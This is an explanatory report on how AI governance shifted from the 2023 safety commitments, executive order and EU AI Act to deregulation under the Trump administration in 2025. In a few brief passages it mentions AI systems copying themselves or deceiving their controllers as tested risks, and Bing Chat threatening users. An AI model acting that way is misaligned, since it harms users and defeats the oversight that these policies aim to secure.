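# Why AI governance turned from safety commitments in 2023 to deregulation and competition with China in 2025

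## What governments had agreed on AI by the end of 2023

AI governance covers the laws, official standards and promises through which governments try to influence how companies build and use artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the G7 group of rich democracies all produced measures meant to make the most powerful AI systems safer, and China signed one of them. By the end of 2025, governments had reversed much of this. The US government had revoked its main order on AI safety, adopted a plan for "winning the race" and tried to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws, while the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI law. Some oversight returned in 2026.

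The AI governance measures of 2023 differed greatly in legal force, and several were not binding.

### From ChatGPT to the first warnings

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. Within four months, 58% of US adults had heard of it, according to Pew polling cited in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). By then OpenAI had also released a stronger model, GPT-4.

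Public warnings soon followed. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a halt if the companies would not. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. Governments were therefore hearing warnings from the industry as well as from its critics.

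Investment in AI surged during the same months. Google's management declared a "code red", Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million in June. Kraus describes a fear of missing out that grew alongside fear of the technology. The commercial pressure that people later blamed for the retreat from safety already existed when the safety measures began.

### Two sets of voluntary promises

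The White House acted first, when President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July, seven companies announced commitments at the White House: those four, or their parent firms, plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta, according to the fact sheet preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more firms joined in September, when officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

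The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight pledges by AI companies. The most concrete is on red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws. Companies promised to check, with outside experts, whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit holes in software, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, share information about risks, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. The last two pledges, on research into social harms and on using AI against problems such as cancer and climate change, are too general for anyone to check.

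Pledges about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, so they applied to no product on sale in July 2023. Models at that level are known in AI policy as frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding duties.

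The voluntary commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said yes and Nvidia said its position had not changed, but several others answered in generalities, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. These responses are weak evidence that companies abandoned the commitments. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas covered. The pledges were easy to drop partly because they required little, and much of what they did require was work the companies would probably have done anyway.

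The G7 then agreed on a similar list. As the group's president in 2023, Japan started talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. At the end of October, G7 leaders endorsed the main product of those talks, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said that its drafters "built heavily upon" the White House commitments, and the two texts share whole passages, including the concern about models that copy themselves. The code's eleven actions are broader, covering a system's whole life from design to use and adding personal data, copyright and technical standards.

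It is legally weaker still, because no named company signed it at the start. The governments called it "voluntary guidance", said each jurisdiction could apply it in its own way, and offered it for use while they worked out more lasting rules. They promised to develop ways to monitor compliance but did not include any.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the strongest American measure, an executive order, on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eight principles. The first is safety, and the others cover competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. This breadth later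 let opponents attack the order as social policy without saying much about its safety provisions.

Most of the executive order's clauses assign tasks to federal officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy had the same time to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had to report on AI and cybersecurity in banking. The AGORA archive's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies the whole order as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector.

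Section 4.2 was the exception. There Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents certain powers over private industry for the sake of national defence, and told the Commerce Department to demand information from companies within 90 days. The duty fell on anyone developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model": roughly, a large general model that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, by automating powerful cyberattacks or by deceiving the people meant to control it. Such a company had to report three things on a continuing basis:

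- its training plans and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model's weights and how they secured them;
- the results of its red-team tests and what it had done about them.

Officials could not easily tell in advance which models would be dangerous, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. An amount of training computation above which legal duties apply is called a compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity,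 would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they get less than the theoretical maximum out of their chips.

A second set of clauses required the Commerce Department to propose rules making US cloud companies report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks.

The reporting clauses required a company to tell the government if its tests went badly, but they did not create a licensing system and gave officials no power to keep the model off the market. The requirements rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The Defense Production Act remained law, so a president could ask for the reports again.

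### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with about 150 people attending. The main result was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government and backed by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China.

The governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people lost control of them. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments to act were weak. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged companies to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities. They also accepted that national approaches might differ and that regulation should be "pro-innovation and proportionate". A government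 could therefore cut its AI rules later and still claim, with some justification, to be acting within the declaration.

On the second day, some of the countries and the leading companies agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). This plan was also voluntary. Participating governments promised to build up their testing "depending on their circumstances", and companies promised to support independent tests of their next models. Britain launched an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and the United States set up its own the same month. All the countries present welcomed a scientific report, led by Bengio, on AI risks.

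Several participants at the summit argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some went much further and suggested that, in certain cases, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. Participants left these ideas for later meetings, which South Korea and France had agreed to host.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union went further and negotiated a general law on AI. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly issued. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a political deal in December 2023 after three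 days of talks.

The Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they can do. In a set of questions and answers reproduced as EU Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Commission described four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a few practices outright, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and building facial-recognition databases by scraping the internet.
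- **High risk.** These are systems used where errors can seriously harm people, such as software that filters job applications, marks students, assesses borrowers or helps run the water supply. Their makers must check them against requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security before selling them.
- **Transparency risk.** Users of a chatbot, for instance, should know that they are dealing with a machine.
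- **Minimal risk.** Most AI systems fall here and face no new duties.

Rules based on how AI is used are hard to apply to a model that people can use for almost anything. Negotiators therefore added separate rules for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Their makers must draw up technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

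The European threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of the American figure. The Commission explained that it captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models of the day. Biden's threshold probably captured no model then in existence. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the European threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which most start-ups could not afford, though a well-funded one like Mistral could.

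The EU's AI Act came with fines, unlike anything agreed in Washington, Hiroshima or Bletchley. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) lists fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties. National authorities would do much of the enforcing, and a new AI Office inside the Commission would supervise general-purpose models.

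In December 2023, however, none of this was law. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announced a provisional agreement that Parliament and the Council still had to adopt. They did so in spring 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its duties were to apply in stages: bans after six months, rules for general-purpose models after twelve, most high-risk rules after twenty-four and the remainder after thirty-six. This schedule gave companies time to prepare and opponents time to lobby. The European Commission now expects the roll-out to end in August 2028.

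### What it would take to undo each measure

| Measure | Who was bound | Legal force at the end of 2023 | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July) | Seven companies, later more | None; a public promise | Ignoring it |
| G7 code of conduct (October) | Nobody; addressed to developers of advanced AI | None; voluntary guidance | Ignoring it |
| Executive Order 14110 (October) | Federal agencies; through them, developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters | Binding on agencies; reporting duties under the Defense Production Act | One president's signature |
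| Bletchley Declaration and testing plan (November) | 28 countries and the EU; for testing, a smaller group of countries and companies | None; a political statement | Ignoring it |
| EU AI Act (December) | Makers and users of AI in the EU market, once in force | None yet; a provisional deal | Before adoption, a lost vote in Parliament or Council; afterwards, a new EU law that both must pass |

Three of the five measures could lapse without anyone deciding to end them, and a fourth could be ended with a signature. The fifth would be hard to repeal but was not yet law. The American reporting duties were also still pending, because the Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to impose them. Quite possibly, none of the five measures had placed any company under a legal duty by the end of 2023.

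The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a procedure for adjusting the details of a law without passing a new one. The threshold had not changed as of July 2026, according to the Commission's *Article 51*.

The weak instruments in the table made a later retreat easy, but they don't explain why anyone wanted one. Governments could just as easily have replaced the promises with laws, which the White House and several people at Bletchley had called for as the next step.

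### Reversals and their possible causes

A reversal is the withdrawal, weakening or delay of an AI safety measure that a government had adopted or proposed. The revocation of Order 14110 is a clear case, and a delay to the AI Act also counts, even though the Act survives. If politicians only talk less about danger and more about growth, that is a change of emphasis. For example, the G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not contain the word "safety", as Kraus points out, but the leaders did not withdraw their 2023 code. Changes in how company bosses talk are also changes of emphasis. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by leading AI executives and found them more polarised, and on the whole more trusting in technology, after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence about the climate in which governments worked, but it doesn't show whether they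 repealed any rules.

A voluntary promise can lapse through neglect, without a date or document to record its end. A count of reversals will therefore understate how much changed in places that had relied on such promises.

Four explanations for the reversals are in circulation:

- **Competition with China:** governments came to see safety rules as a handicap in a contest they had to win, a way of presenting AI policy known as race framing.
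- **Industry lobbying:** companies that stood to lose from regulation persuaded or paid for a change of course.
- **Changed governments:** voters brought in leaders, above all Trump, who had opposed the measures from the start.
- **Capability surprises:** AI advances that policymakers did not expect, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, changed what they thought was at stake.

Kraus attributes the shift mainly to the Trump administration, and also to geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success. The causes in any such list are hard to separate because they can affect one another. For example, a lobbyist can use competition with China as an argument, and a new president can hire that lobbyist. Three questions help to distinguish the causes.

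Did the cause come first? Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order before R1 appeared, so R1 cannot be the source of that promise.

France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election and under the same president it had had since 2017. Kraus uses this to argue that Trump cannot fully explain the shift away from AI regulation. Comparisons with other countries are weaker evidence after January 2025, because the US government began pressing them to loosen their rules, so Trump may have influenced their policies too.

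If lobbying or fear of China was holding back safety rules, the rules should have recovered as that cause weakened. Whether they did is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because causes rarely weaken one at a time. The return of some federal oversight in 2026 offers a chance to try, since Trump was still in office and a change of president can't explain it.

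## Opposition before the 2024 US election

### France, Germany and Italy against rules for models

In November 2023, within weeks of the Bletchley summit, the EU's three largest economies came out against binding rules for general-purpose AI models, then usually called foundation models. The AI Act was almost finished. The European Parliament had decided in June to put obligations on the makers of these models, and some other EU countries supported the idea. When France and Germany asked for the rules to be removed, Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, who advised the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, that as they left the room he would have given the Act a 10% chance at most.

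In a joint paper, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Companies would follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions for breaking them, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). The one firm requirement was that developers produce a model card, a short document explaining how a model works, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. The law would apply to particular uses of AI. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, gave the example of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT app would fall under the Act while GPT-4, the model behind it, would not.

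The case for regulating uses is that a model has no purpose of its own, so the danger depends on whether someone uses it to write birthday poems or to screen job applicants. But when a firm builds a screening tool on GPT-4, only OpenAI can inspect or repair the underlying model. Voss replied that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, the same duties Parliament wanted to put in the law.

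France's new position reversed its own proposal, made only 18 months earlier, to extend the Act to general-purpose models, as Kraus points out. Since then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and France had gained a company to protect, Mistral. Three founders with backgrounds at American technology companies had started it in April 2023, and by the summer it had a lobbying office in Brussels. Social Europe reported that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron, ran Mistral's relations with the EU.

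O had changed his mind too. As a minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more regulation, even if this meant different rules from the United States. A year later, as a co-founder and adviser of Mistral, he warned that the AI Act "could kill" the company. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness, and he sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI. Much of this comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels. The group also reports that France's ethics authority had forbidden O to lobby his former government colleagues and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest.

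Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met the head of the European Commission's digital department about two months after the company began, and dined with Macron at the Elysée Palace. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, later wrote that the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate AI applications but not models, and the government adopted that position.

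This is good evidence of access, and Polu's remark is unusually direct evidence of influence. But Macron had been courting start-ups since 2017 and may have needed little persuading. The joint paper discussed helping European companies to "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". European governments were therefore describing AI as a race in official policy 14 months before Trump's second term, although the French and German governments were worried about American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

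The three governments got part of what they wanted. The December deal imposed binding duties and fines instead of the self-regulation they had sought. But Corporate Europe Observatory found that negotiators had deleted most of the obligations Parliament proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and had limited the heavier duties to models above the compute threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable". In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would offer Mistral's models on its servers. Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been acting as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The partnership weakened the argument about European independence, but it doesn't show that Microsoft had directed Mistral's lobbying the year before.

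### Investors, the Republican platform and an idle Congress

American investors made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture-capital firms in Silicon Valley. In July 2024, they said in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) that bad government policy was the greatest threat to start-ups and that American technological supremacy depended on them. On this view, a rule that Google can handle by hiring a few more lawyers may put a ten-person company out of business, which weakens the country.

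The argument is weaker against rules that applied only above the compute thresholds of 2023, because few start-ups could afford to train a model that large. A critic at Tech Policy Press also thought the firm was acting out of self-interest, since stronger consumer protection could hurt the companies in which it had invested. Later that month, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) compared the two candidates' policies on AI, cryptocurrency and tax. Horowitz and Andreessen both endorsed Trump.

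Trump promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal Biden's executive order, which was then at most about two months old, according to Defense One (2024). The Republican Party put the promise in its election platform, which a party committee adopted on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates approved a week later (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). Republicans called the order "dangerous" and objected that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They wanted AI development based on free speech and "human flourishing" instead. The platform's passage on AI does not mention China.

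Trump pledged the repeal more than six months before Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed him, so he did not make the pledge in return for their endorsement. Companies may have lobbied his campaign earlier, but the stated reasons for the pledge were mostly the Republican Party's usual complaints about Democratic regulation and liberal bias in technology.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden's sweeping use of executive power had made AI a party issue and "derailed the bipartisan momentum" for a law. Senators of both parties still worked together after Biden's order. Two Democrats and two Republicans, led by the Democratic majority leader Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers and campaigners, and published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024.

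The four senators proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. They left regulation to the Senate's committees to handle bill by bill, rather than drafting a general AI law. Several narrower bills were in progress, including one, which OpenAI supported, to give the US AI safety institute a legal basis. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law. It had no such law to repeal, but its inaction left American policy dependent on an executive order that the Republican candidate had promised to revoke.

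### What senators heard

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. The hearings give some idea of how senators were thinking. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses to find assumptions about AI that witnesses and senators shared. The study sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped excerpts from the hearings into themes.

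The most prominent beliefs were that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. He also said that a gold rush was under way and that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen.

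People who held the third belief often also warned about China. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia urged senators to protect the American lead, and Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, cautioned them against copying China's state-led regulation. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party and said he wanted AI that strengthened democracy and open markets. Senators, including Democrats, were thus concerned about competition with China before any of the 2023 safety measures existed.

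Leach goes further and argues that the technology industry supplied most of the witnesses and shaped how senators understood AI. The evidence for this is thin. The paper gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen participants, although there were 21. Its list identifies eight people only as technology industry. The industry has a majority only if Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Margaret Mitchell are also counted, and all three had publicly criticised the industry or warned about its products.

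Leach also coded the testimony alone, so it is unknown whether another reader would have found the same themes in the same passages. A second reader was especially important because Leach was looking for industry influence. The paper also doesn't report how often each theme appeared. The quotations show that senators of the majority party voiced these beliefs, but not where the senators got them. Some events around the hearings also fit the argument badly. At the first hearing, Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed such a licensing system.

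### California's SB 1047

With Congress stalled, the most serious American attempt to regulate developers of frontier models came from California. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the state senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, but only if the computation also cost over $100 million. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million to train such a model further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

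The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. Similar harm by a model acting with little human supervision also counted, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. Developers would have had to:

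- write a safety plan before training began, publish a version of it, and be able to shut down any model under their control;
- test a model before release, keep detailed records of the tests, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
- let employees take safety concerns to the authorities without punishment.

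Unlike the White House commitments and the G7 code, the bill's duties were enforceable, because the attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener softened the bill as it advanced. Fortune (2024) reported that late amendments replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped a planned regulatory body, though the final text still created a nine-member board to approve new thresholds. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to avoid critical harm, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that it would not happen, as they would have under an earlier draft. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then told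 Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stressed that it was not certain, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that one federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. It supported Biden's order and the new federal safety institute, and cited both as evidence that the federal government was dealing with the problem. Two former employees answered that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed. OpenAI could reply that it had asked for federal regulation, but in August 2024 there was little prospect of any. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce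 also called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

Some of the most effective opponents were Democrats. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the tests needed to enforce the bill did not yet exist and that it focused on hypothetical disasters and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they were held responsible for what others did with them. She also thought no entrepreneur would build on a model its developer could switch off. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

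The shutdown objection was largely mistaken. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had explained in June that developers need only be able to shut down models they controlled, so a downloaded copy would keep running. Lofgren's concern about open-weight models was better founded, since the final text still required developers to take reasonable care over copies that others had cheaply modified.

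Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September for two main reasons. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether a system was used with sensitive data or for critical decisions. The two objections are in tension, because extending the bill to small models would have burdened many more companies. The second is close to France and Germany's earlier position in Brussels, that governments should regulate uses of AI more than models.

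Newsom did not reject regulation in general. He said that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that the state might be justified in acting alone if Congress did nothing. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous 30 days. He did not mention China, though he began by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A sponsor of the bill protested in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had thrown away the country's best chance of responsible safeguards. It is unclear from his message whether the arguments persuaded him or he feared for an important industry.

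Newsom, Lofgren and the investors all asked for more evidence before governments imposed strict rules. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made this case most fully after the election. In *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), he welcomed the veto and argued that governments should go beyond existing law only once they understood which risks AI added to those of ordinary computer systems. This demand is reasonable if the evidence arrives in time and someone publishes it.

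Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that waiting will produce the evidence policymakers need. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to release it. When Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The paper recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document, test and report. Much of SB 1047 consisted of such rules, so a lack of evidence was a weak reason to veto those parts. It was a better reason to hesitate over the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because the ban depended on tests that scientists were still developing.

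### New safety measures in 2024

Governments and companies were still adding safety measures during the same months. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish frameworks setting out the level of risk from their models they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was more demanding than anything in the White House commitments, although companies would set their own limits and faced no penalty for breaking them.

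More governments also set out to test models themselves. Kraus records that Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for safety institutes, and that in autumn 2024 the United States announced an international network that also included Australia, the EU and France. That autumn the United States also signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, after seeking exemptions for private companies.

Colorado went further and passed a binding law that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 with stated reservations, and lawmakers later postponed it. The law regulated uses of AI, which made it much closer to the EU's high-risk rules than to SB 1047. The EU's AI Act, adopted that spring, was the main case of a government imposing binding duties on model makers.

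### How much had changed before Trump won

When Americans voted on 5 November 2024, no government had repealed any of the five main measures of 2023. Opponents had succeeded mainly against rules that were not yet law, by weakening the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and stopping SB 1047. Protection of local companies, which made their case partly through lobbying, fits both results better than a change of government, which explains neither. France still had the same president, Newsom had been governor since 2019, and many of the American politicians who resisted SB 1047 belonged to Biden's party. Competition with China was a supporting argument in Washington and in OpenAI's letter, but it was not the main reason given by Newsom or in the Republican platform.

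If Kamala Harris had won, Biden's executive order would probably have survived, since she had helped launch the administration's AI policy. A comprehensive federal law would still have been unlikely. The election therefore mattered most for measures that depended on the president. OpenAI had cited the order and the federal safety institute as reasons for California not to enact its AI safety bill, and Newsom had cited the institute's work when he vetoed it. Donald Trump, who had promised to revoke the order, won the presidency five weeks after the veto.

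## What the Trump administration changed between January and July 2025

### The revocation of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, without giving a reason related to AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 Biden-era measures. The AI order is item (ggg), between one on vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening paragraphs complain about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and AI appears only in the title of Biden's order.

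Revoking Biden's order ended the instruction for the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, says the department did not propose a detailed rule for these reports until September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. The department had not finished the rule when he left office.

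By January 2025, most of the deadlines in Biden's order had passed and agencies had completed much of its other work. Cancelling the order did not withdraw the guidelines officials had already published under it, so Trump told his domestic and economic policy advisers to review what agencies had done under all the listed measures and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

As with the Defense Production Act, Trump left the emergency authority over malicious cyber activity in place but dropped Biden's instructions to use it. Biden's order had amended a 2015 order declaring a national emergency over such activity. In March, Trump told Congress that this emergency remained in effect, in a letter printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

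### Order 14179 and the call for comments

Three days later Trump signed an order specifically about AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which is little more than a page long, he made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave officials three tasks:

- The president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had 180 days to lead the writing of an action plan.
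- The same advisers had to go through everything agencies had done under Biden's order and pick out whatever was, or might be, an obstacle to the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.
- The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

The review's standard was loose, because officials could discard any measure that might hinder the administration's AI policy. But they had to examine each measure separately, so guidelines on testing or security could survive.

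The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) said that Trump was "fulfilling his promise" to revoke a Biden order that imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI development. This was an exaggeration, since the main duty the order placed on companies was to report. By July, officials said instead that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That claim is easier to defend, because Biden's White House had described its voluntary commitments as a first step towards binding rules.

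On 6 February the government invited the public to comment on the coming plan by 15 March. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) sought proposals that would strengthen American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" away from companies. Officials had settled the direction before asking, but their long list of possible topics still included risks, safety standards and ways to explain a model's outputs. AI companies were among those who responded. Respondents had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution, which makes it harder to tell who suggested a given passage of the final plan.

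### Biden's chip rule and data-centre order

Biden had issued several AI measures in his last week in office, and Trump was slower to undo them. The largest was the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued on 13 January 2025. It extended to most of the world the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools that the United States had used since 2022 to hold back China's AI industry.

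The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. Close allies faced the fewest restrictions. Most other countries could import only a capped number of advanced chips, though the cap could rise if the provider met strict security and reporting rules or the country reached an understanding with the US government. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not import any of these chips.

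The Commerce Department also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would require a licence. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), officials would normally refuse one because of "the risks associated with the most advanced AI models". The department exempted open-weight models because the best of them were less powerful than the best closed models.

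On 14 January Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* notes that developers would have to meet high labour standards and buy an appropriate share of American-made chips. Two days later Biden signed a cybersecurity order directing agencies to speed up their use of AI to defend their networks.

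Neither of these orders was among the 78 measures Trump revoked. The omission looks deliberate, because the list includes an order that Biden signed on 16 January, in his final week. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the data-centre order stayed in force until 23 July, when Trump replaced it with his own. He kept the cybersecurity order but amended it.

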